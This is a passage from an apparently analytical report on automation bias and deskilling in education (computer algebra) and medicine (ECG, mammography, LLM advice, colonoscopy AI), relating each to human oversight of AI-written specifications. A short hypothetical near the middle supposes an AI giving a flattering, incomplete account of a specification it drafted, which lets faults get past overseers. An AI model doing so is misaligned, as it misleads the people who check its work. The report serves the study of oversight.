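A count like this leaves out the size of each effect, and a small study can miss a real loss. Students may also have gained from changes in teaching that came with the technology. Most of the studies that tried to isolate the technology's effect by keeping factors such as the textbook, homework and teacher the same found no significant difference in overall achievement.

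Barton also reports King's 1997 analysis of 30 studies of college mathematics. Students who learned with computers or graphing calculators did significantly better on procedures than the comparison group when they could use the technology in the test. Without it, they did worse, but not significantly.

### Victoria's common exam without tools

The largest comparison comes from Victoria, where in 2006 schools could choose between two versions of a final-year course in functions, algebra, calculus and probability. Students used a computer algebra system (CAS) in one version and a graphics calculator in the other.

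Both versions had a two-part exam. All students sat the same one-hour paper, worth 40 marks, without technology. They then sat a two-hour paper, worth 80 marks, with the tool they had learned to use. The first paper measures unaided performance and gives schools a reason to keep teaching hand methods. The second can include problems that would take too long by hand.

These are the average marks on the paper without technology, as Norton and colleagues report them for 2006 and Leigh-Lancaster, Norton and colleagues (2008), in *The 2007 Common Technology Free Examination for Victorian Certificate of Education (VCE)*, for 2007:

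| Year | CAS students | Their average out of 40 | Other students | Their average out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 538 | 21.2 | 16,057 | 21.1 |
| 2007 | 1,528 | 18.6 | 13,705 | 16.9 |

The CAS students did as well as the others in the first year and slightly better in the second. The 2007 gap was statistically significant but only about 0.14 standard deviations. In a general test that June, the CAS students had scored 25.1 out of 35 on the mathematics questions and the others 24.4, a lead of about 0.12 standard deviations. The CAS group may therefore have been slightly stronger to begin with, so the results are better evidence that CAS did no harm than that it helped.

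Schools chose which version to teach, and Leigh-Lancaster and colleagues say that high-achieving schools had generally been more inclined to keep the older one. If so, the CAS group would have been at a disadvantage, although low-achieving schools may also have been cautious, according to the same researchers. Several of them worked for the state authority that set the curriculum and the exams, so they were assessing their own employer's policy.

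The comparison group also had graphics calculators, which had been standard in the course since 1998. The results therefore show the effect of adding symbolic algebra to a calculator and don't cover students who learned everything by hand. Both versions of the course also required the same mental and by-hand skills, and both papers attribute the similar results to this shared requirement.

On the 2006 paper with technology, the CAS students averaged 22.0 marks on the longer questions shared by both versions, compared with 19.9 for the other students. They were also 19 percentage points ahead on the absolute value equation.

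The CAS students did much worse on two questions about conditional probability. Norton and colleagues suggest that the methods taught contributed to this. The older course used tree diagrams, which suited the questions, while the CAS course also taught a method based on matrices (tables of numbers), which made the questions harder. A tool can therefore affect results indirectly, by changing which methods a course includes.

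The comparison ended in 2010, when Victoria moved all students to the CAS version. The paper without technology remains, and it was still worth 40 marks in 2024, according to VCAA's *2024 VCE Mathematical Methods 1 external assessment report*. But because there is no longer a group without CAS, it would be hard to tell whether CAS was the reason if marks on that paper fell now.

Some teachers in Victoria think the tool is overused. Alex Blanksby, a tutor who also leads mathematics curriculum work at an education organisation, complained to EducationHQ of a "CAS-first approach to everything". Blanksby fears that students rely too heavily on the calculator and never acquire key skills. This is one teacher's impression, but the 2006 and 2007 results don't rule it out, because teaching may have changed since then.

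### Denmark after 2005

Denmark made a bigger change when it reformed its upper secondary schools in 2005. The ministry's rules required schools to treat mathematics software as an essential tool, including for solving equations and for calculus. CAS was also meant to support the learning of skills and concepts, as well as carry out complicated calculations.

Here too, students who took mathematics for two years sat a written exam in two parts, one hour with only pencil and paper and three hours with almost any aid. The three-hour part was hard to finish in time without some use of CAS. The part without tools predated the reform. Brown reports in *The transition from scientific calculators to computer algebra systems* that from 2000, students at the highest level sat a separate two-hour paper without calculators or formula books.

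The evidence of trouble with computer algebra systems (CAS) comes from a single class. *The Didactical Contract Surrounding CAS when Changing Teachers in the Classroom* (Jankvist, Misfeldt and Marcussen, 2016) describes a second-year class that Marcussen, an experienced teacher, took over after its regular teacher had gone on leave. The students had used CAS since their first day at the school. Marcussen found that his teaching was not working and asked Jankvist and Misfeldt, both education researchers, to observe. They visited three times over about five weeks.

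In the first lesson, the students had to differentiate (√*x* + 3)(√*x* − 3), which they had already tried for homework. Multiplying out the brackets gives *x* − 9, whose derivative is 1. Only one student had noticed this shortcut when doing the homework. When Marcussen asked the class to work without CAS commands, most students reached the answer after about ten minutes, but several had trouble with the fractions. One student multiplied out the brackets to get (√*x*)² − 9, but didn't notice that (√*x*)² is *x*, and applied a rule for much more complicated functions.

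The second lesson was about designing a can with as little metal as possible. For a can with radius *r* and volume *V*, the area of metal is

*A* = 2π*r*² + 2*V*/*r*

Marcussen worked through an example with a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres, so the last term was 2000/*r*. The students then had to repeat it by hand for 400 cubic centimetres. Some opened a screenshot of the worked example in a drawing program and changed the numbers. A common mistake was to replace 2000 with 400 instead of 800. A CAS would not have exposed this mistake, because it would have found the best radius for the wrong formula.

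The third example came from homework in which students had to find where *x*³ − 3*x*² + 4 rises and falls. The method is to find where its derivative is zero, at *x* = 0 and *x* = 2. Two students said they had found the zeros of the function itself, although its value at *x* = 0 is 4. When the researchers asked one student why the class hadn't simply plotted the graph, the student answered, "You're not supposed to do that!"

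Jankvist and colleagues argue that heavy use of computer algebra systems (CAS) had weakened the students' algebra, and that unclear rules about when to use CAS made the problem worse. The students were used to one teacher's expectations, but their next teacher sometimes banned CAS, sometimes allowed it and sometimes mixed it with hand methods.

This is good evidence that such problems can occur in a class that relies on CAS, but it doesn't show how common they are or that CAS caused them. The researchers had no similar class without CAS for comparison and no earlier test of these students, and students who learn by hand make algebra mistakes too. They also visited this class because its teacher had raised concerns, so it was unlikely to be typical. Danish schools introduced CAS at different times, with some waiting until after the first Christmas. Comparing how students who started early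 and late scored in the hour without tools would give much stronger evidence about the reform.

### Which skills to keep

A school that adopts a computer algebra system (CAS) has to decide which hand skills still matter. Carlsen (2019), in *What algebraic knowledge may not be learned with CAS*, took ten years of exercises from the Faroe Islands' final written exam after ninth grade and worked out which techniques each one requires with and without CAS. The comparison suggests that students who always used CAS for these exercises might not learn fundamental algebraic structures.

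For example, a student who solves 5*x* − 6 = 15 by hand has to know that adding 6 to both sides leaves the solution unchanged, but a student can type the equation into a "solve" command without knowing this. A correct answer therefore no longer shows that the student understands what an equation is. Carlsen analysed exercises and didn't test any students, so the analysis identifies what an exam might stop measuring. Teachers could still teach those things in other ways.

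Examiners can also change the questions. Brown compared Danish exams from 1994 and 2000, including a version that three schools used for an early trial of CAS, and found that most questions had changed little. In one of the few that had changed more, students taking the ordinary paper had to calculate an area and a volume for a given function. The CAS version put an unknown *a* into the function and also asked which value of *a* made the volume equal to π times the area. Another question asked students to explain why an equation had no solution. Such questions test whether students can plan and explain a solution, but Brown warns that their more technical wording can make them harder for some students.

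Herget and colleagues tried to settle which skills students should keep by imagining an exam without even a simple calculator and asking what they would put in it. They sorted questions into three groups: those students should always be able to answer by hand, those they would leave to software, and those on which they disagreed or could not decide. Here are some of their examples:

| Task | By hand | Undecided | Leave to software |
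|---|---|---|---|
| Factor a whole number | 15 | | 30 |
| Solve a linear equation | 5*x* − 6 = 15 | | 5*x* − 6 = 2*x* + 15 |
| Solve for *x* when *a* is unknown | *ax* = 5 | *ax* − 6 = 15 | |
| Factor an expression | *x*² − 4 | *x*² + 4*x* + 4 | *x*² − *x* − 6 |
| Solve a quadratic equation | *x*² = 4 | *x*² + 4*x* + 4 = 0 | 9*x*² = 4 |

Their basic rule was that people need to be able to do a single elementary step, and software can do the repetition. For example, factoring 15 takes one step and factoring 30 takes two. The most radical result was dropping the quadratic formula from the list of skills students must have.

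They did not want students to practise only the easy questions. For the simple skills to last, students might need to practise harder examples, including some from the software column. Teachers could test the first-column skills at any time until the end of school, so students would have to maintain them.

Herget and colleagues disagreed about why hand skills matter. Some thought people need to be able to calculate to recognise the structure of an expression, such as seeing that *x*² + 4*x* + 4 is (*x* + 2)². But school projects in Austria had produced some evidence that students can learn to choose a strategy with the help of technology without developing the matching calculation skills.

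The list came out of a two-day discussion and was meant to be provocative. It was not based on any test of whether students who had only the skills in the first column could use a CAS well. The method is still useful, because asking what belongs in an exam without tools forces people to say exactly which skills they want to keep. People who oversee specifications could ask whether reading a postcondition or finding a missing clause belongs in such an exam.

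### Order, practice and exams

Heid's students and the Danish class both used the software from the beginning, so starting early doesn't explain why some results were good and others bad. Heid's students followed a plan that set out what the software would do and when they would learn to do it themselves, while the Danish students had to guess which methods their new teacher would accept.

Continued hand practice is a more likely explanation. Heid's students had three weeks of it, the children in the calculator studies had traditional lessons as well, and both courses in Victoria required skills without technology. Students remembered less about procedures where the emphasis moved away from them, as in the reform course that Garner and Garner studied. It is unclear how much practice students need, but Heid's result suggests that they may need much less than a traditional course provides,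 at least to pass an exam soon afterwards.

An exam without tools probably helps, since it gives teachers and students a reason to practise what it covers. It is not enough by itself, because the Danish class was also preparing for one. The part without tools took up a quarter of the written exam time in Denmark and a third in Victoria, but that difference seems too small to explain much.

None of these studies varied the order of teaching, the amount of hand practice and the exam separately. A school system could vary hand practice alone by randomly assigning classes to different amounts of it, giving them all the same CAS, and testing them without the CAS a year later.

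The results also bear on whether overseers need to practise proving to judge specifications. Garner and Garner's reform students understood concepts better than the traditional students despite being worse at procedures, so stronger conceptual understanding doesn't always require stronger procedural skill. But the reform students had learned some procedures too, so the study doesn't show that people can understand the concepts without learning any.

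A CAS also leaves more of the work to people than current AI does. Someone has to turn the problem of the can into a formula before a CAS can solve it, so students who use one still practise stating problems precisely. An AI model can read the problem in plain English, write the formula and solve it. Overseers who let AI write their specifications would lose this practice, so the good results from Heid and Victoria may not carry over to them.

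## Computer advice in reading heart traces and mammograms

Doctors have long read heart traces and breast X-rays with suggestions from a computer. These suggestions are wrong often enough to test how people respond to errors, which the classroom studies could hardly do because computer algebra systems rarely give wrong answers. Researchers have compared doctors' decisions when the suggestion is right, when it is wrong and when there is none, as is needed to detect automation bias.

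### How the advice reaches the doctor

An electrocardiogram (ECG) shows the heart's electrical activity as a trace. Software in the machine measures the waves and prints a suggested reading, such as "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke. The doctor accepts or overrules the reading. By 2005 most modern ECG machines had this feature, according to the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian (2005). Its researchers found that the printed rhythm was often wrong.

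Detection software for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, marks areas that might be cancer so that the person reading the film doesn't overlook them. It doesn't give a diagnosis. The reader looks at the film and the marks and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two kinds of mistake that wrong computer advice can cause. In an error of commission, the doctor follows wrong advice, such as a false reading on a printout. In an error of omission, the doctor fails to act because no prompt appeared, as when the software leaves a cancer unmarked and the doctor judges the mammogram normal.

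In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias in health care, aviation and human–computer interaction. Wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, according to a summary by Ethical Psychology (2026). This is a relative increase, so doctors who would otherwise get 20 cases in 100 wrong would get about 25 wrong. The effect varied with people's trust in the system, their confidence and their experience of the task.

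### Heart traces

In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had internal medicine residents (doctors still in specialist training) each read ECGs both with and without the computer's printout, in random order. Cardiologists had decided which findings each ECG contained. The residents got 48.9% of the findings right without the printout and 55.4% with it.

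Correct printouts raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. Incorrect ones lowered it by about 8, although a drop of that size could have been chance (p = 0.13). Firmer evidence comes from how often the residents agreed with the computer's mistakes, which was 35% of the time without the printout and 68% with it. Some residents would have been wrong anyway and only replaced their own mistake with the computer's, which may be why agreement changed much more than accuracy.

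A wrong computer reading can also change what doctors do without changing how they read the trace. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents heard a short case, interpreted an ECG and chose a treatment. An erroneous computer reading shifted their choice of treatment but not their interpretation. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern among residents reading breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still followed the estimate when choosing what to do next. A test of specification skill that only measured whether people understand what a specification permits could miss this kind of harm, because it occurs when they decide whether to accept.

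Doctors make these mistakes with real patients too. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 primary care patients in a Swedish region whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of these two rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong for 89. Doctors left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners they should not have had. Since every trace came with a computer interpretation, the study can't show how many mistakes the doctors would have made without one.

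### Marks on mammograms

In 2004, Taylor and colleagues published an experiment in which 50 trained readers each examined 180 mammograms twice, once with computer marks and once without, in random order. Sixty of the mammograms showed cancer. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, suspected that the average hid help for some readers and harm to others. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without marks. They scored each reader's ability, also without marks, as

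ability = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy cases recalled

The readers scored from 0.37 to 0.76, on a scale where recalling everybody would score 0 and reading perfectly would score 1. A statistical model then estimated how the marks changed the chance of recall for each combination of reader and cancer.

For the 44 less able readers, the marks raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most able readers, they lowered detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or about 13 of 90 readings. The software had correctly marked only four of those 15. It tended to miss the same cancers that people missed, so it helped least with the cancers readers found hardest. A good reader may have dropped a correct suspicion because the software hadn't marked the spot.

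The result for the ablest readers is fragile. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were. Readers who ranked highly partly because of luck in one session would also tend to do worse in the other, regardless of the software's effect. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because readers' ability scores were not significantly related to the share of cancers they caught (p = 0.08), but with 50 readers this is weak evidence. They found no significant effect when they repeated the comparison using only the cancers the software had missed.

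Other experiments make it more plausible that the software does harm when it fails to mark a cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, used a set of films in which the software had missed many of the cancers. Radiologists caught significantly fewer cancers with its help than without it. Patient Care's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reports a study in which detection of marked cancers was almost the same with the software (83.1%) as without it (82.7%), but detection of unmarked cancers fell from 37.4% to 30.1%.

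*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews similar results with newer AI. In one study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The test set contained far more AI errors than readers would encounter in a clinic.

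Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the films correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. The drop within each group overstates the harm from wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of right advice. Separating the two would require readings made without any advice.

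People may also defer to human advisers. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell about equally in both cases.

Screening can still find more cancers with computer help. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two people. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial measured what readers and AI achieved together, so readers could have become more dependent on the AI without affecting these figures.

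### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor a complete diagnosis with reasons, which is closer to what an overseer gets from an AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received a version in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

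Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the errors caused the lower scores. But every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the second group would have done better without it. It also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it.

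In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues did record what doctors thought before they saw any advice. They tested 46 doctors from 21 countries on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered a question alone and then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it cites. The doctor judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. CORA's wrong answers were real mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

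Chanda and colleagues report enough counts to work out how the 736 decisions divide:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right before seeing it | Doctor right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Overall accuracy rose by 12 points, although it fell by 18 points on the questions that CORA got wrong. The gain dominates because CORA was right seven times out of eight. If *a* is the share of questions on which the advice is right, the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, is

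change = 16.1*a* − 18.5(1 − *a*)

This is positive whenever *a* is above about 53%. If doctors kept reacting the same way, advice that was wrong almost half the time would still raise their average. They would probably trust such poor advice less, but the calculation shows that a better average reveals little about the cases where the advice is wrong.

In the 48 decisions where the doctors began with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own answer 31 times. The cited passages seem to have strongly influenced this choice. Doctors who thought that at least one passage supported CORA's wrong answer gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases, while those who saw no support gave it up in 2 of 25. A passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question.

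These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Doctors already inclined to accept the answer may have rated the passages more generously, so the citations may not have caused the change of mind. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered each question without AI, and a second look alone might have corrected some mistakes.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of harm. It reports that pathologists lost accuracy after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations. This is a fair measure of total harm with that system, but because it includes the many observations in which the AI was right, it doesn't show how often the pathologists caught the AI's mistakes.

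### Why warnings have done little

More accurate advice reduces the total number of errors, but the remaining ones can be harder to catch. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people show more automation bias with highly accurate systems. People who check more, for example by looking up a drug in a reference work, follow wrong advice less often. But attempts to make people check, including training about the bias, reminders to verify and practice with a system that fails, have had little success. Some people open the information that contradicts the advice and still don't notice the contradiction.

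Checking also takes effort, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to confirm independently. The strength of the bias also appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A laboratory volunteer who is not responsible for a patient may therefore behave differently from a doctor who is.

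### Whether doctors later read worse alone

All of these experiments measure decisions people make while they can see the advice. A doctor who follows a wrong printout might still read the next trace well alone, so the results are not evidence of deskilling.

Studies of deskilling are much rarer. Sánchez searched four databases for studies of how doctors perform without AI after using it, and found only one study with direct evidence, on colonoscopy. A single reviewer chose the studies, and the search for recent evidence went back only to 2015, so it could have missed older work on ECG printouts or mammogram marks.

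Doctors often misread ECGs without computer help. EMOttawa Blog's *Computer based ECG interpretation its use in the ED* (2021) summarises a review of 78 studies in which medical students read 42% of ECGs correctly, residents 56%, practising physicians 69%, and cardiologists and doctors training in cardiology 75%. These figures can't show whether decades of computer printouts are to blame, because they don't compare doctors who learned with printouts to doctors who learned without them. ECGs may just be hard to read. Printouts are now standard, so a comparison group would be hard to find, as it is in Victoria since every student moved to computer algebra.

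Some studies of trainees test more directly whether people fail to acquire a skill when a computer helps them learn. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, with diagnostic software or with an expert teacher. They averaged 38 points after studying alone, 52 with the software and 54 with the expert. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reviews two studies of medical students who trained with AI. The training improved students' ability to find hip fractures in one study but made no significant difference to their reading of chest X-rays in the other. Students in the hip study practised on 100 cases and those in the chest study on only 15, and the chest software was less accurate.

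These results suggest that software can teach people to read images, at least in the short term. But the software was a tutor in a short course, which is different from giving a trainee the answer to every case for years. The same review also credits AI with educational potential because trainees diagnosed 55% of brain scans correctly with it and 30% without it. That comparison measures how much AI helped trainees during the task, not how much they learned from it.

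### A specification with a favourable summary

Suppose an AI drafts the sorting specification with only the order clause, then quotes that clause to support its summary, "This guarantees a correctly sorted list." The quotation is accurate and relevant, but it doesn't show that the specification is complete. An overseer who checks less carefully because of it would be making much the same mistake as a doctor persuaded by a passage about the right disease. If the AI instead lists three possible problems but not the missing clause, the overseer may overlook it, much as a doctor may overlook a cancer the computer hasn't marked.

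Given the medical studies, it is reasonable to expect that some overseers would approve faulty specifications they would have rejected when working alone, though the studies don't show how often. Deference could be worse with specifications, because a radiologist can check a mark by looking at one part of the film, while an overseer has no particular place to look for a missing clause. On the other hand, an overseer can test a specification on the spot, for example by seeing whether it accepts the empty list, and a radiologist has no comparable way to test a film.

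People who wrote down their judgement before opening the AI's summary would at least see when the summary had changed it. This would not protect them enough by itself, because the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study committed to an answer first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

A direct experiment would give overseers a mix of sound and faulty specifications, each randomly assigned a favourable summary, a critical one or none. If overseers approved more faulty specifications with a favourable summary than with none, the summary would have caused the difference, and affirmation bias alone could not explain it.

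## Colonoscopy before and after AI assistance

The only direct evidence of deskilling that Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video live and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Some clinics have used it on some days or in some rooms but not others, so researchers can see how the same doctors perform without it.

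### The adenoma detection rate

The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas a patient has, so a single examination can't be judged right or wrong. But over hundreds of similar patients, a doctor with a low rate is probably missing some.

Patients whose doctors have higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination or to die of it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, suggests that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. The letter warns that AI could weaken the link because it helps doctors find more tiny adenomas, and the value of finding those is unclear.

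The rate also depends on the patients. Older people have more adenomas, so a doctor who starts seeing younger patients will find fewer even if the doctor is as skilled as before.

### Four clinics in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

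The researchers went back through the records from September 2021 to March 2022, about three months on either side of the change. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The main comparison covers only examinations without AI, in the first two columns here:

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
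|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Colonoscopies with at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between doctors, and found an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). At that ratio, a patient with a 28.4% chance of having an adenoma detected before AI was introduced would have had about a 21.5% chance afterwards.

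### How much a change of patients could explain

The patients before and after were different people, and the second group was slightly younger. Doctors found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of those aged 60 or over. If *s* is the share of patients aged 60 or over, the expected detection rate is

rate = 14.8% + 20.8% × *s*

The median age fell from 62 to 59, and the published age ranges suggest that *s* fell by about 6 points, which would lower the detection rate by just over 1 point. For age alone to lower the rate by 6 points, *s* would have to fall by 29 points, for example from 55% to 26%. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the rate by about half a point, since men have more adenomas. Age and sex together therefore explain less than 1 point of the fall.

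A change in patients' reasons for having a colonoscopy is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its national bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had more time for other patients and took more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the clinics began using AI to 1,382 afterwards.

Suppose the doctors' skill stayed the same and the 587 extra patients simply had fewer adenomas. They would make up 42% of the later patients. If *p* is the detection rate among them, the fall would need

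0.42 × *p* + 0.58 × 28.4% = 22.4%

This gives a *p* of about 14%, roughly the rate for patients under 60. The extra patients can't all have been that young, so they would have had to be unusually healthy for their age to explain the whole fall. But even at a rate of 20%, they would account for 3.6 points of the fall, and the remaining 2.4 points would be too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

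The published data can't settle this, because the reason for the examination is unknown for 35% of patients before and 40% after.

The detection rate with the AI on was also lower than expected. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same AI raised detection by about 20%. If the patients and the doctors' skill had stayed the same, the rate on AI days should have been about 34%, but it was 25.3%. The rate would fall with or without AI if patients had fewer adenomas, or if doctors inspected less of the bowel, because the software can only mark what the camera shows. A lapse in attention only on days without AI would not explain the low rate on AI days.

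The share of specifications that an overseer rejects would have the same weakness as a measure of skill. It could fall because the overseer got worse at finding faults or because the AI got better at writing specifications. Seeded faults avoid this problem because the examiner knows how many there are.

### Other objections and the authors' replies

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report withdrawal times, which are how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. A doctor who hurries may find less. The clinics did many more of these examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been rushed. But they had stopped doing screening examinations, so their total workload may not have grown. Budzyń and colleagues list the missing times as a limitation.

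Another concern is that the study included only 19 doctors. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, whose change could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the later examinations but account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. Their high initial rate may have been partly luck, in which case it would probably have fallen anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the two clinics that had the highest initial rates and the largest falls.

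The researchers chose short study periods to leave less time for other changes, and they argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. However, the study compares autumn with winter, and Sánchez lists seasonal variation as one possible explanation. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would have continued, levelled off or reversed.

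Other measures did not clearly get worse, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, say is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). But that is a 20% fall, about the same as the relative fall in the detection rate, so it gives little reason to doubt a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. That is more reassuring for patients, although advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

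The study also had no comparison group of clinics that never received AI. A study of the American health service for veterans did have one. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, researchers randomly chose which facilities would receive AI. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it. The small fall shows how much the rate drifted without AI. Similar figures from Polish clinics without AI would have shown whether detection fell there too. The American study can't show whether doctors lost skill, because it had no record of which examinations used AI. The health service has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which will leave it without a comparison group.

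Budzyń and Romańczyk at first sounded confident, saying in an interview published by The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in December 2025, when they and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied to letters in the same journal. They called the study "hypothesis-generating" and said further clinical studies would have to determine whether the effect was real.

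### Lost skill or changed habit

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI during colonoscopy, and another in which people reading mammograms found less when they expected computer support.

This mechanism is a change of habit more than a loss of skill. The doctors might still find as many adenomas if they searched as carefully as before. They had decades of experience and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma.

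A doctor who has stopped searching carefully may only need a reminder or regular feedback, while one who has lost the ability to recognise adenomas needs retraining. To find out which has happened, researchers could give doctors recorded examinations with known adenomas, tell them that no AI will help and ask them to do their best. Doctors who did as well as before on this test but worse in the clinic would have changed their habits.

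Likewise, a formal examination would show how well overseers can find faults when they are trying hard, but not how carefully they read the fortieth specification of the week. Measuring that would require planting faults in their ordinary work.

A third possibility is that doctors shift their effort to other parts of the job. In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps (growths in the bowel, including adenomas) might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

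### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates are not directly comparable to the Polish ones:

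| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

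The less experienced doctors appear to have kept some of their gain mostly because the share of examinations done by each doctor changed. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and they were among the four with the lowest rates at the start. If every doctor had kept the same rate as in the first phase, the group's rate in the last phase would have been 35.8%. These doctors also gained well over a year of experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss. A comparison group that trained for the same period without AI would have shown how much improvement to expect.

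Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. They tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If doctors become less attentive because they expect to have the AI back the next day, they might recover once they know they won't.

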